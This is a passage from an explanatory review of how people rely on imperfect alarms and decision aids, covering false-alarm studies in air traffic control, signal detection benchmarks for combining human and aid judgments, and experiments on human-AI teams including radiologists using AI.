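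Checking so many false alarms may not have been worth the effort. When 10% of alarms were true, participants faced about 42 alarms in a block of 100 containers. They would have been right about 38 times if they had ignored every alarm, and were right about 41 times by checking most of them. They earned two points for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one, so the improvement was worth roughly 13 points. But participants whose alarms were true half the time or less sent about 14 fewer chemical orders per block than their counterparts in the first experiment, which lost them about 21 points. Checking was clearly worthwhile when half the alarms were true.

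Manzey and colleagues also found that a few misses could have a large effect. In their second experiment, participants checked almost none of the green lights when 98% were correct, but about 40% of them when 93% were correct. The researchers suggested that misses might affect reliance more strongly than false alarms affect compliance. They saw no sign that false alarms reduced reliance, which conflicts with the Illinois and blurred-digit results. But they had not designed their experiments to test this, and whenever they made more of the alarms true, the green lights became less accurate.

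### Real alerts in air traffic control

*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored true alerts or responded more slowly, as the cry wolf effect would predict. The study examined aircraft tracks around 495 real-world alerts that two aircraft were about to come too close. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did leave more alerts unanswered, but controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

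The group's conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers 497 alerts from five facilities and reports a similar false alert rate of 47%. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more cases in which aircraft came too close.

This evidence is important because it comes from professionals doing their real job, but with only five facilities to compare, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. The controllers also had two advantages over most of the students: they could check each alert against their radar screens, as participants could in the later chemical plant experiments, and about half of their alerts were true. People who can't check, or whose alarms are nearly always false, may behave quite differently.

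Other estimates of false alerts are higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en route centres were a nuisance. They based this partly on whether and when controllers responded, so their figures can't show whether the controllers were right to ignore those alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* also reports that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. Not responding isn't necessarily disuse, because a controller who has already turned the aircraft has no need to respond.

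### Disuse or good sense?

If people can't tell true alarms from false ones, they do better to respond to all of them than to none when

cost of ignoring a true alarm / cost of responding to a false one > number of false alarms / number of true alarms

For the detector with the 16% positive predictive value, the right-hand side is 495/95, or about 5. A collision is far more than five times as bad as an unnecessary climb, so a pilot who ignored such an alarm about a collision would be making a grave mistake. A programmer could reasonably ignore equally accurate warnings about faults in code if each took ten minutes to investigate and an overlooked fault led to half an hour of extra work later. Each ten-minute investigation would save only about five minutes of that work on average.

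When operators can't check an alarm and a miss would be disastrous, Manzey and colleagues recommend a binding rule that they respond every time. Airlines already require this of pilots when the cockpit's collision avoidance system sounds. The rule removes the temptation to respond only as often as alarms tend to be true, but crews must then manoeuvre for false alarms too.

Whether operators should respond to alarms that are usually false is less clear when they have other information. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examines an extreme case from West Africa, where a system for controlling high-altitude traffic issued 315 short-term conflict alerts in 11 months, or about one a day. Experts who reviewed them classified 313 as false. A mid-air collision could be bad enough to justify responding even when so few alerts are true.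 But the controllers also had other alerts, which worked accurately and helped them anticipate conflicts. If those had already revealed the two real conflicts, the controllers would have lost nothing by ignoring all 315 short-term alerts.

The habit of ignoring an alert can still be dangerous if it spreads to other alarms. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* describes how this could happen if frequent false conflict alerts made the same sound as other alarms, such as the low-altitude warning. A controller who had sensibly learned to ignore that sound might then ignore it when an aircraft was too close to the ground.

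## How well could a person do with an imperfect aid?

Most people who work with an aid also have evidence of their own, such as a glimpse of the hillside or a radar screen. Researchers can use signal detection theory to calculate the best performance a person could achieve by combining that evidence with the aid's advice. This is the most demanding benchmark for disuse.

The person in the earlier table of error rates has a d' of 2 (about 84% right alone), and the aid has a d' of 3 (about 93%). Assuming that half the cases contain a signal, that misses and false alarms are equally bad, and that the two make their errors independently, the person would make 67 errors in 1,000 cases by copying the aid, instead of 159. It isn't obvious that the person can improve on that, since the aid is much the better judge.

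### Two criteria instead of one

Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion model (1985) has become the usual account of how people work with an aid that gives yes-or-no answers, according to Bartlett and McCarley's *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017). The aid judges the case first, and its answer changes the probability that a signal is present. The person should therefore need less evidence to report a signal after a "yes" and more after a "no".

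The size of the change depends on how predictive the answer is. The criterion can be written as a ratio, β, which is how many times likelier the person's evidence must be if a signal is present than if it is absent. When both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best values are

β after "yes" = (1 − p(signal given "yes")) / p(signal given "yes")

β after "no" = (1 − p(signal given "no")) / p(signal given "no")

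The probability of a signal given "yes" is the aid's positive predictive value, and the probability of a signal given "no" is one minus its negative predictive value. In the worked case these are 0.933 and 0.067, so β should be about 1/14 after a "yes" and 14 after a "no". The person should therefore overrule the aid only when their own evidence favors the opposite answer by more than 14 to 1, which means they would have been more than 93% sure of that answer without the aid.

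To find where the criterion lies on the person's own scale of evidence, take the natural logarithm of β and divide by the person's d':

c = ln(β) / d'person

The result is a distance, in standard deviations, from the midpoint between the noise and signal curves, which is where this person should put their criterion when working alone. Here ln(1/14) is about −2.64, so the criterion should be at −1.32 after a "yes" and at +1.32 after a "no". A more sensitive person would move it less, because the points where the evidence reaches 14 to 1 are closer to the midpoint. With a d' of 3, the two positions would be −0.88 and +0.88.

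When dangers are rare, a person may still need quite strong evidence of their own after the aid raises an alarm. The earlier detector watched for a danger present in 1% of cases, and only 16% of its alarms were true. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a person without the detector should report a danger only when their own evidence favours one by at least 99 to 1. After an alarm, they still need evidence of about 5 to 1, so they should not act on the alarm without looking for themselves.

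### What the two achieve together

The pair's hit rate is an average of the person's hit rates under the two criteria, weighted by how often the aid answers "yes" and "no" when a signal is present. The false alarm rate works the same way for cases without a signal. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the formulas, where Φ is the reverse of the function z and turns a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion:

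hit rate = HRaid × Φ(d'person/2 − c after "yes") + (1 − HRaid) × Φ(d'person/2 − c after "no")

false alarm rate = FARaid × Φ(−d'person/2 − c after "yes") + (1 − FARaid) × Φ(−d'person/2 − c after "no")

HRaid and FARaid are the aid's own hit and false alarm rates. With the numbers from the worked case:

hit rate = 0.933 × 0.990 + 0.067 × 0.375 ≈ 0.949

false alarm rate = 0.067 × 0.625 + 0.933 × 0.010 ≈ 0.051

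Together, the person and the aid have a d' of z(0.949) − z(0.051), or about 3.27, and are right about 95% of the time. Although the person is much less accurate than the aid, their contribution cuts the errors from 67 in 1,000 to about 51.

An ideal user would overrule the aid very rarely. In 1,000 cases they would overrule it about 35 times and be right about 25 times. They would still go along with it in 42 of the 67 cases it gets wrong. Their disuse rate is therefore 1% and their misuse rate is 62%. This is the best that this person can do, even though the misuse rate looks terrible.

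In the earlier table, the person who sometimes overruled the aid had about the right misuse rate, 60%. They did worse than they could have because they rejected 6% of the good advice, six times as much as they should have. An observer who saw only how often they accepted wrong answers would probably have told them to trust the aid less, which would have made their results worse.

In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) used this optimal strategy as the benchmark, and participants consistently fell short of it.

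### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

An aid that answers only "yes" or "no" leaves out how strong its evidence is. Bartlett and McCarley built an aid with a d' of 3 that judged whether a pattern of dots was mostly orange or mostly blue, and in some of their experiments it also displayed the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". For this aid, a reading of 2.14 favours orange by about 600 to 1, while a reading of 0.1 favours it by only about 1.3 to 1. Without the number, the person sees "orange" both times and can only give each answer the average weight, 14 to 1.

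A person who can see the aid's graded evidence does best by adding it to their own, after weighting each by the d' of its source. The gain follows from a short calculation. On signal cases the person's evidence averages +1 and the aid's +1.5, so the weighted sum averages 2 × 1 + 3 × 1.5 = 6.5. On noise cases it averages −6.5. The two averages are 13 apart, and because the errors are independent, the variance of the sum is 2² + 3² = 13. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

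d' = 13 / √13 = √13 ≈ 3.61

In general, the pair's d' is the square root of d'person² + d'aid². In the worked case, the pair now makes about 36 errors in 1,000 cases, an accuracy of about 96%. No way of combining independent evidence from these two judges can do better.

### Simpler ways to combine two judgements

Few people could do this weighting in their heads, so it helps to know how well cruder rules would do. Bartlett and McCarley compared several, and the table applies the main ones to the worked case, where R is the aid's reliability.

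| Rule | Formula | d' | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting of graded evidence | d' = √(d'person² + d'aid²) | 3.61 | 96.4% |
| Uniform weighting of graded evidence | d' = (d'person + d'aid) / √2 | 3.54 | 96.1% |
| Optimal contingent criteria | as above | 3.27 | 94.9% |
| Best decides | d' = the larger of the two | 3.00 | 93.3% |
| Defer to the aid with probability R | hit rate = R × HRaid + (1 − R) × HRperson | 2.91 | 92.7% |
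| Coin flip when the two disagree | hit rate = (HRaid + HRperson) / 2 | 2.42 | 88.7% |

For the last two rules, the false alarm rate has the same form as the hit rate, and d' follows from the two rates.

Uniform weighting, in which the person weights the aid's evidence and their own equally, reduces performance surprisingly little here. It does well only when the two judges are fairly evenly matched, as *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* shows for pairs of people. By the paper's formula, the weaker judge's d' must be at least 41% of the stronger one's, or the pair would do better to rely on the stronger judge alone. In the worked case, the ratio is 67%.

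Both random rules do worse than copying the aid every time, for the same reason that probability matching does worse than an all-or-none response to alarms. Anyone who weighs the aid's advice without any sense of when it is likely to be wrong has the same problem. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) concludes that such a person would do better to always accept the advice or always ignore it. The contingent criterion model avoids this problem because the person overrules the aid only when their own evidence is unusually strong.

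Some rules score better on d' than on accuracy. Suppose the pair reports a signal whenever either of them does, a rule that Pollack and Madans studied in 1964. Its d' in the worked case is about 3.09, slightly better than the aid's. But it produces 107 false alarms and only 5 misses, or about 113 errors, as many as the coin flip. This rule would suit a task where misses are much more serious than false alarms. Where they are equally serious, the rule's bias toward reporting a signal cancels the benefit of its extra sensitivity.

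### The gain is largest between equals

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, computed the best possible d' for many combinations of a person and a yes-or-no aid. They then found a simple formula that comes close to the results:

d' ≈ √(d'person² + d'aid² − 0.3 × d'person × d'aid)

It resembles the formula for optimal weighting, with a deduction for the information lost in a yes-or-no answer. In the worked case it gives 3.35, a little above the exact 3.27.

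Their exact results show that a good judge and a poor one together do little better than the good one alone. When the person and the aid both have a d' of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. If the aid's d' is only 0.5, it raises the person's from 1 to about 1.08. If the aid's d' is 2, adding a person with a d' of 1 raises it to about 2.06, which hardly seems enough to justify employing the person. When abilities differ this much, even a small mistake in weighting the two judgments can wipe out the benefit.

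Meyer and Kuchar also worked out what happens when the person moves their criterion too little or too much in response to the aid. Moving it too little brings the pair's performance closer to the person's unaided performance, and moving it too much brings it closer to the aid's. In the worked case, a person who moves the criterion half as far as they should makes about 70 errors in 1,000 cases, slightly more than the 67 they would make by simply copying the aid. A person who moves it twice as far as they should makes about 64. Ignoring the aid completely leads to 159 errors, so trusting this aid far too much does less harm than trusting it too little. With an aid less accurate than the person, too much trust is the greater risk.

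### When errors are not independent

The gain depends on the person being right in some of the cases where the aid is wrong. If their errors were independent, the person working alone would be right in about 56 of the aid's 67 error cases, and might correct the aid in those. But people and aids often make errors for the same reasons. A tree stump that the detector classifies as a crouching soldier may well look like one to the person too. When they share errors in this way, the person can catch fewer of the aid's errors, and their agreement with the aid is weaker evidence that it is right.

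If the person is wrong every time the aid is, no rule for choosing between their answers can beat copying the aid. The benefit can disappear with much less overlap than that. With graded evidence, a correlation of 0.3 between the random errors in the two sets of evidence would lower the best possible d' from 3.61 to about 3.21. At a correlation of two thirds it would be 3, which the aid achieves alone. Meyer and Kuchar, who also assume independence, warn that their estimates of the maximum benefit are probably too high for this reason.

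Overlap does further damage if the person fails to notice it. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a decision maker who treats an AI's recommendation as independent although both draw on some of the same evidence. In their example, a physician counts key test results twice by adding them to a recommendation that already takes them into account. A weak AI can make this physician's decisions worse than having no AI when the overlap is moderate. When the overlap is high, it is always best to let either the physician or the AI decide alone. These results come from a mathematical model and don't show how many real tasks have that much overlap.

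In the same framework, a person and an aid can sometimes achieve more together than their separate abilities would suggest. If a disease is very rare, the physician's evidence and the AI's may each be too weak to justify treatment, which makes either one nearly useless alone. If they draw on different evidence, however, the two together may justify it. How much an aid can add therefore depends on what the person already knows, as well as on the aid's accuracy.

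### Reliability and costs

The ideal user in the worked case also knows exactly how reliable the aid is. If they thought it was right 84% of the time instead of 93%, they would overrule it too often and make about 60 errors in 1,000 cases instead of 51. That is still fewer than they would make by always following the aid, so a moderate mistake about its reliability does limited harm.

A person who doesn't know how the aid's evidence relates to their own is in a harder position. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examines when such a person can be certain to gain from an AI. New information is normally useful, but this person also has to know in which direction the new part of it should shift their judgment. A gain can be guaranteed if the person and the AI tend to err on different cases, but the person can safely use less of what the AI adds if they tend to err on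 the same ones. This standard is strict because it protects against the worst case, and someone content to do better on average could use more.

Unequal losses from the two kinds of error are easier to handle. Meyer and Kuchar multiply both values of β by the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss, with each loss measured against the right answer in the same situation. If the loss from a miss is ten times as large, β in the worked case falls from 14 to 1.4 after a "no" and from 1/14 to 1/140 after a "yes". The person should then report a signal on modest evidence even when the aid has found nothing, and should almost never reject its "yes".

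The model also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the aid's answer changes only the person's criterion and not the quality of their evidence. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto in which people seemed to have a different sensitivity when an alert was present, perhaps because they looked more carefully. An alert that makes people look more carefully could help more than these formulas predict.

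### The best threshold for the pair

So far the aid's threshold has been set to make the aid itself as accurate as possible. Sorkin and Woods (1985) say in *Systems with Human Monitors* that designers usually choose it this way. They analysed a person and an automated monitor as a single detection system and showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the pair. The best setting for the pair depends on how the person monitors, and so on how busy that person is with other work.

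In the worked case the two settings are the same, because signals are as common as noise, both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the person examines every case. Suppose the person is busy and looks only when the aid reports a signal. They can correct some of its false alarms but none of its misses, so the aid should report signals more readily. Lowering its threshold by 0.2 standard deviations reduces the pair's errors from 59 to 57 in 1,000 cases. The reduction is larger with a more capable person. If the person's d' were 3, lowering the threshold by half a standard deviation would reduce the errors from 46 to 35.

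A designer can also set the aid's threshold too low for the pair. Suppose again that the person examines every case, but that a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. An aid working alone should lower its threshold by 0.77 standard deviations, which would produce 116 false alarms in 1,000 cases. If the designer lowers it by only 0.5, the aid produces 79 false alarms, and the pair's mistakes do about 4% less harm in total. The smaller shift works better because the person is also more inclined to say "yes".

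*An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds* (Lehto, 2000) reports a test of this idea in a driving simulator. Drivers earned money for safe decisions about overtaking, and a system warned them when the gap was probably too small. The system missed no dangerous gaps but gave frequent false alarms when it used the threshold that was best for a single detector. When the threshold was calculated for driver and system as a team, the system gave no false alarms but missed some dangerous gaps. Drivers did best with the team threshold. The other threshold was still better than no warnings, although four of the ten drivers sometimes ignored the warning and overtook dangerously.

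That supports the theory's main prediction, but the drivers who ignored warnings may have been reacting to the earlier false alarms. If so, part of the advantage of the team threshold came from avoiding the cry wolf effect, which the formulas leave out because they assume the person always makes the best use of the aid.

The same problem arises for aids that learn from data, which developers usually train to be as accurate as possible on their own. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) considers a person who can either accept an AI's recommendation or solve the problem themselves. It trains models to maximise the expected results of the two together, given the person's skill and how serious mistakes are. On several real datasets, the most accurate model did not always give the best results for the team.

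## How far short of that do people fall?

People with a good aid often make fewer errors than they would alone, but more than they would by copying the aid every time. Bartlett and McCarley measured this shortfall in three experiments at Flinders University in Australia, with 40, 37 and 36 participants.

### Sorting an imaginary mineral

Participants played geologists sorting samples of a fictional mineral into orange and blue strains. Each sample was a square of tiny orange and blue dots, about 52% of them in the dominant colour. After practice, participants judged 100 samples alone and 100 with the aid. They knew the aid was right 93% of the time, saw its answer before each sample, and learned after each judgement whether they had been right.

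In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed the strength of its evidence as a number, and participants knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. The third experiment added a running score, with five points for a right answer and minus five for a wrong one.

| Experiment | What the aid showed | Hit rate, alone and aided | False alarm rate, alone and aided | Gain in d' |
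|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colour and strength | 0.82, 0.90 | 0.14, 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 2 | Colour only | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.13, 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 3 | Colour and strength, with points | 0.82, 0.90 | 0.14, 0.10 | 0.58 |

(A hit here means calling an orange sample orange, and a false alarm means calling a blue one orange.)

Assuming the two strains were equally common, participants made about 157 errors per 1,000 samples alone and 98 with the aid. They would have made 67 by copying the aid's answers. The person in the worked case, whose abilities closely match theirs, would make 51 by optimally combining the aid's answer with their own evidence. The aid therefore gave participants a little over half the benefit it could have.

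Across the three experiments, participants' aided d' was 0.29 lower than if they had left every decision to whichever was better, themselves or the aid. For most of them, that was the aid. Their aided d' was 0.69 lower than the best use of the aid's yes-or-no answers would have allowed. Of the simpler rules, deferring to the aid with a probability equal to its reliability matched their results most closely, but they leaned towards the aid's answers much less than that rule implies, so they were probably doing something else.

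Seeing the advice first did not make these participants rely on it too heavily, although the Cameron experiments might have suggested it would. Bartlett and McCarley cite a 2006 experiment in which people relied on an aid about equally whether its answer came before or after the image.

Participants gained no more from an aid that displayed the strength of its evidence than from one that did not, although this information should have helped a great deal. Using it required no difficult arithmetic. If the person in the worked case followed the aid whenever its number was above 0.5 and trusted their own eyes otherwise, they would make about 44 errors in 1,000, fewer than is possible with the colour alone. Bartlett and McCarley suggest a similar rule and conclude that participants seem to have disregarded the numbers entirely.

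The points made no clear difference either. But they were worth nothing outside the experiment, and everyone received the same ten Australian dollars, so larger rewards might still have an effect.

Bartlett's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, includes these experiments and also tests whether participants would do better if the aid expressed its evidence differently. The aid gave raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, verbal descriptions, or words combined with a position on the screen. Participants used the aid very inefficiently in every format.

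### Two ways of using the aid badly

On average, participants adjusted their criterion in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. When Bartlett and McCarley fitted the contingent criterion model to the data, the average criterion was −0.54 after "orange" and +0.60 after "blue", while the best positions were about −1.19 and +1.19.

That cannot fully explain participants' errors, because a person with a d' of 2 who moved their criterion this far would make about 77 errors in 1,000, and participants made 98. Someone who instead took the aid's answer on a random 35% of samples and decided the rest alone would lean towards the aid by about the same amount on average. But they would make about 127 errors, because they would often defer to the aid when their own evidence was strong and ignore it when their evidence was weak. Participants' results fall between the two.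 Some of the difference may come from averaging over people with different abilities and habits.

The two strategies fitted the 2017 data almost equally well. In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) compared them again in two experiments, in which people used numerical readings to decide whether a signal was present. The task was harder for some participants because their readings varied more. The researchers found that a mixture fitted best, with people moving their criterion too little on some trials and either deferring to the aid outright or ignoring it on others.

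A person who mixes the two strategies will sometimes accept the aid's answer without thinking and at other times overrule it on weak evidence. An observer could easily mistake the first for misuse and the second for disuse, and the same person can do both within a minute.

### Better aids, larger shortfalls

Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave participants an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved participants' performance, but the 60% aid did not. Yet participants came close to the best performance possible with their aid only when they had the 60% aid, and they used the 96% aid less efficiently than the 85% aid.

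This pattern appears if people depend on every aid to about the same degree. The table shows a person with a d' of 2 who moves their criterion by 0.4 standard deviations towards the aid's answer, however reliable the aid is. This person would make 159 errors in 1,000 alone and about 94 with an aid that is right 93% of the time, which is close to the number in the 2017 experiments.

| Aid's reliability | Errors from copying the aid | Errors with the fixed shift | Fewest possible errors |
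|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 158 | 154 |
| 85% | 150 | 110 | 93 |
| 96% | 40 | 88 | 34 |

It is best to almost ignore the 60% aid, so a small shift is about right. With the 96% aid, the best shift is about 1.6 standard deviations, and a person who shifts by only 0.4 loses most of the aid's benefit. Replacing the 85% aid with the 96% one could prevent 59 errors in 1,000, but this person avoids only about 22 of them. A manager who buys a better aid may well be disappointed by the results and wrongly blame the aid.

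Similarly, if the task gets harder and the person's d' falls from 2 to 1, they should move their criterion twice as far towards a 93% aid, because their own evidence is much weaker. If they still move it by only 0.4, they will make about 200 errors in 1,000 decisions, compared with 67 with the best shift. With a d' of 2, they would make 94 errors by moving it 0.4, compared with 51 with the best shift.

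Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues tested both predictions in 127 people, varying the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid. Participants fell furthest short of the best possible performance with the most reliable aid and on the hardest task, and they lost substantial accuracy as a result. The researchers conclude that people don't increase their dependence enough when the aid is better or they need it more.

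It is less clear whether the kind of error matters. To test whether people prefer an aid that shares their leanings, Bartlett gave them one that was right 95% of the time in a simulated baggage screening task, and separately varied whether the aid and the person leaned towards reporting a threat. Contrary to earlier findings, false alarms did not harm performance more than misses did.

### People and modern AI

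The Flinders aid was a simulated device with a known error rate, and modern AI might be easier to work with because it can handle richer tasks and explain itself. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the AI in them was not generative. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which, like Cohen's d, is measured in standard deviations.

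People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In more than 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A person who ends up less accurate than the AI in this arrangement must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The average of −0.54 is therefore good evidence of disuse by the aid-alone benchmark, although it covers very different tasks and some of the experiments measured something other than accuracy.

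Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with an experiment in which similar participants did several tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

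That is plausible, but the fixed shift produces a similar pattern without any difference in judgement. In the table of reliabilities, the person with the 85% aid makes 110 errors, fewer than the person or the aid would make alone. With the 96% aid, the same person makes 88 errors, more than twice as many as the aid would make alone. The person uses both aids in exactly the same way, but depends on them too little when the aid is far better than they are.

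Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27). Combinations did better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but that gain could have been due to chance, and creative tasks made up only about a tenth of the results. Users can also keep some parts of an AI draft and change others, which they can't do with a yes-or-no answer.

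Later evidence does not show the shortfall disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have been a sign of progress. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

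The second figure rests on only 171 of those 1,955 results, because the other experiments did not test the AI alone and so cannot show whether people would have done better to let it decide. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the new analysis reached much the same answer as the 2024 one, using almost entirely different studies. If AI improves faster than the people who use it, more tasks will be the kind where human involvement has tended to reduce accuracy.

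### Cadets, civilians and a misleading 45%

*What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 West Point cadets surveyed in 2025 with 702 members of the public from nine countries surveyed in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. They decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which appears to show disuse on a large scale, but the figure needs careful interpretation.

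The figures below cover the easier aircraft and the AI's advice only.

| | Public (1,592 trials) | West Point cadets (516 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed incorrect advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| "Rejected" correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The percentages are shares of all these trials, whether the AI was right or wrong. "Rejecting" advice means not switching to it. The totals are about what we would expect if they covered every easy trial with AI advice (for the public, 702 people × 5 trials × 45% ≈ 1,580). So a cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, saw that the AI agreed and kept their answer seems to count as having rejected correct advice.

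If the AI was right in half of the trials, the public "rejected" about 90% of its correct advice. This is hard to believe unless many of them already agreed with it. The 45% is therefore not a rate of disuse, and comparing it with the 9% does not show that disuse was more common than misuse. According to the study, people may have kept their answer because they were confident in it rather than because they distrusted the AI.

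The figures for incorrect advice are more informative, because switching to a wrong answer is clearly a mistake. A model limited to those trials predicted that the public would follow the incorrect advice 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how well people had done during practice and how much they knew about AI. They suggest that military training may explain it, but the two groups differed in many ways, and the cadets answered three years later, after AI had become much more familiar.

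The survey also described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing tests. Cadets switched their answer almost twice as often for the tested advisers (8.5% of trials, compared with 4.6%). The public switched about equally often for both (11.7% and 11.4%), much as we would expect from the fixed shift. The cadets' results show that people can adjust how much they depend on an adviser, at least a little, based on what they hear about its quality.

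### Radiologists with an AI that outperforms most of them

Experts might combine AI advice with their own knowledge better than students do. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who assessed chest X-rays from past patients. With each X-ray, they saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

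The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its estimates did not improve their average accuracy, even though they moved their own estimates towards the AI's. Seeing the AI's estimates made them more accurate when it was highly confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI never saw, did improve their accuracy.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with the estimates they would have made had they combined the evidence correctly. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. This cannot be their only mistake, because someone who gives useful advice too little weight should still gain from it. The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

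This is the double counting that Amin and colleagues described in theory. An uncertain estimate from the AI may add nothing to what the radiologist has already seen, and a radiologist who treats it as new evidence will change their mind when they should not. Telling these radiologists to trust the AI more would address their tendency to give it too little weight, but it might make the double counting worse.

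*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found automation neglect in an experiment where the AI gave a qualitative recommendation instead of a probability. Participants kept giving weight to their first assessment, even though the AI was often more accurate.

Evidence also comes from ordinary hospital work. Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026), in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, studied emergency X-rays from one centre after radiologists there gained optional access to fracture detection software. In February 2024, the radiologists found about 90% of 567 fractures, roughly the same share as an earlier group found without the software. The software alone found 93.5%.

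Together, the radiologists and the software could have found every fracture, because the software detected all 57 that the radiologists missed and the radiologists found all 37 that the software missed. But following the software every time would have increased false alarms from about 19 to 31, so total errors, counting both misses and false alarms, would have fallen only from about 76 to 68. When Gurabi and colleagues counted patients rather than fractures, the radiologists and the software were equally accurate. The study also does not establish how often the radiologists looked at the software's output, so they may have missed some of the 57 fractures because they never opened it.

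People may depend on an AI more as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined software for detecting blood clots in the lungs and found that radiologists' rate of disagreement with it fell sharply soon after its introduction, then levelled off. Some radiologists continued to disagree with it far more than others. They may have disagreed less because they had learned when the software was right or because they had stopped checking it, and only the first would be an improvement. The Flinders experiments lasted 45 minutes, which is too short to capture either change.

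### Distrust, poor statistics or saved effort?

Distrust alone does not easily explain the shortfall in the Flinders results. A participant who moved their criterion half as far as they should have was acting as if the aid were right about 79% of the time. Yet they had been told that it was right 93% of the time, and could check this against the feedback after every sample. Overconfidence would have to be even more extreme to justify so small a shift. Someone who was right 84% of the time would have to believe they were right about 98% of the time, even though the feedback showed they were wrong on roughly one sample in six. Participants did not estimate either figure, so they could have held such beliefs, but they would have done so despite a lot of contrary evidence.

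The results with aids of different reliability do not show whether a general distrust of machines explains disuse. Participants used a 60% aid almost perfectly, but a person with a d' of 2 who ignored it completely would make only about 5 extra errors in 1,000, so distrust of such a poor aid would barely show. The results from the Cameron students are more helpful, because general distrust cannot explain why they let a 60% detector lead them into errors but made too little use of a 90% one.

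Poor statistical intuition explains more of the evidence. Even without an aid, people move their criterion too little when, for example, signals become rarer or one kind of mistake becomes more serious. Researchers call this "sluggish beta", after the ratio β that describes the criterion. Distrust of machines can't explain it, so at least part of the problem seems to be a general reluctance to adjust decisions to the odds. Participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues, who revised their opinion of an AI only half as far as Bayes' rule required, may have shown the same reluctance. The radiologists' double counting is a different statistical mistake, and perhaps harder to notice.

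Bartlett and McCarley doubt that the difficulty of finding the right weights explains why participants ignored the strength of the aid's evidence, since even equal weights would have worked well. They suggest participants were saving effort, because reading and remembering a number on every trial takes some work. If so, an easier format might have helped, but participants did no better with words than with numbers. Effort may matter more in a busy hospital, where a radiologist has to decide whether opening the software's result is worth the interruption.

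A desire to save effort also cannot explain why participants overruled the aid so often, because the easiest strategy was to copy its answer without looking at the sample. Copying would have cut their errors by about a third. Perhaps they felt they were not there to copy, especially as they had been instructed to use their own best judgement.

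## Is an error-prone aid still worth using?

People usually gain less from an aid than they could, and some gain nothing, so an aid that would help an ideal user may be useless or even harmful to a real one. The best-known estimate of how reliable an aid must be comes from a 2007 review of 20 studies of imperfect alarms and similar aids by the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. They concluded that an aid that is less than about 70% reliable is more likely to harm people's performance than to improve it.

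### Where the 70% comes from

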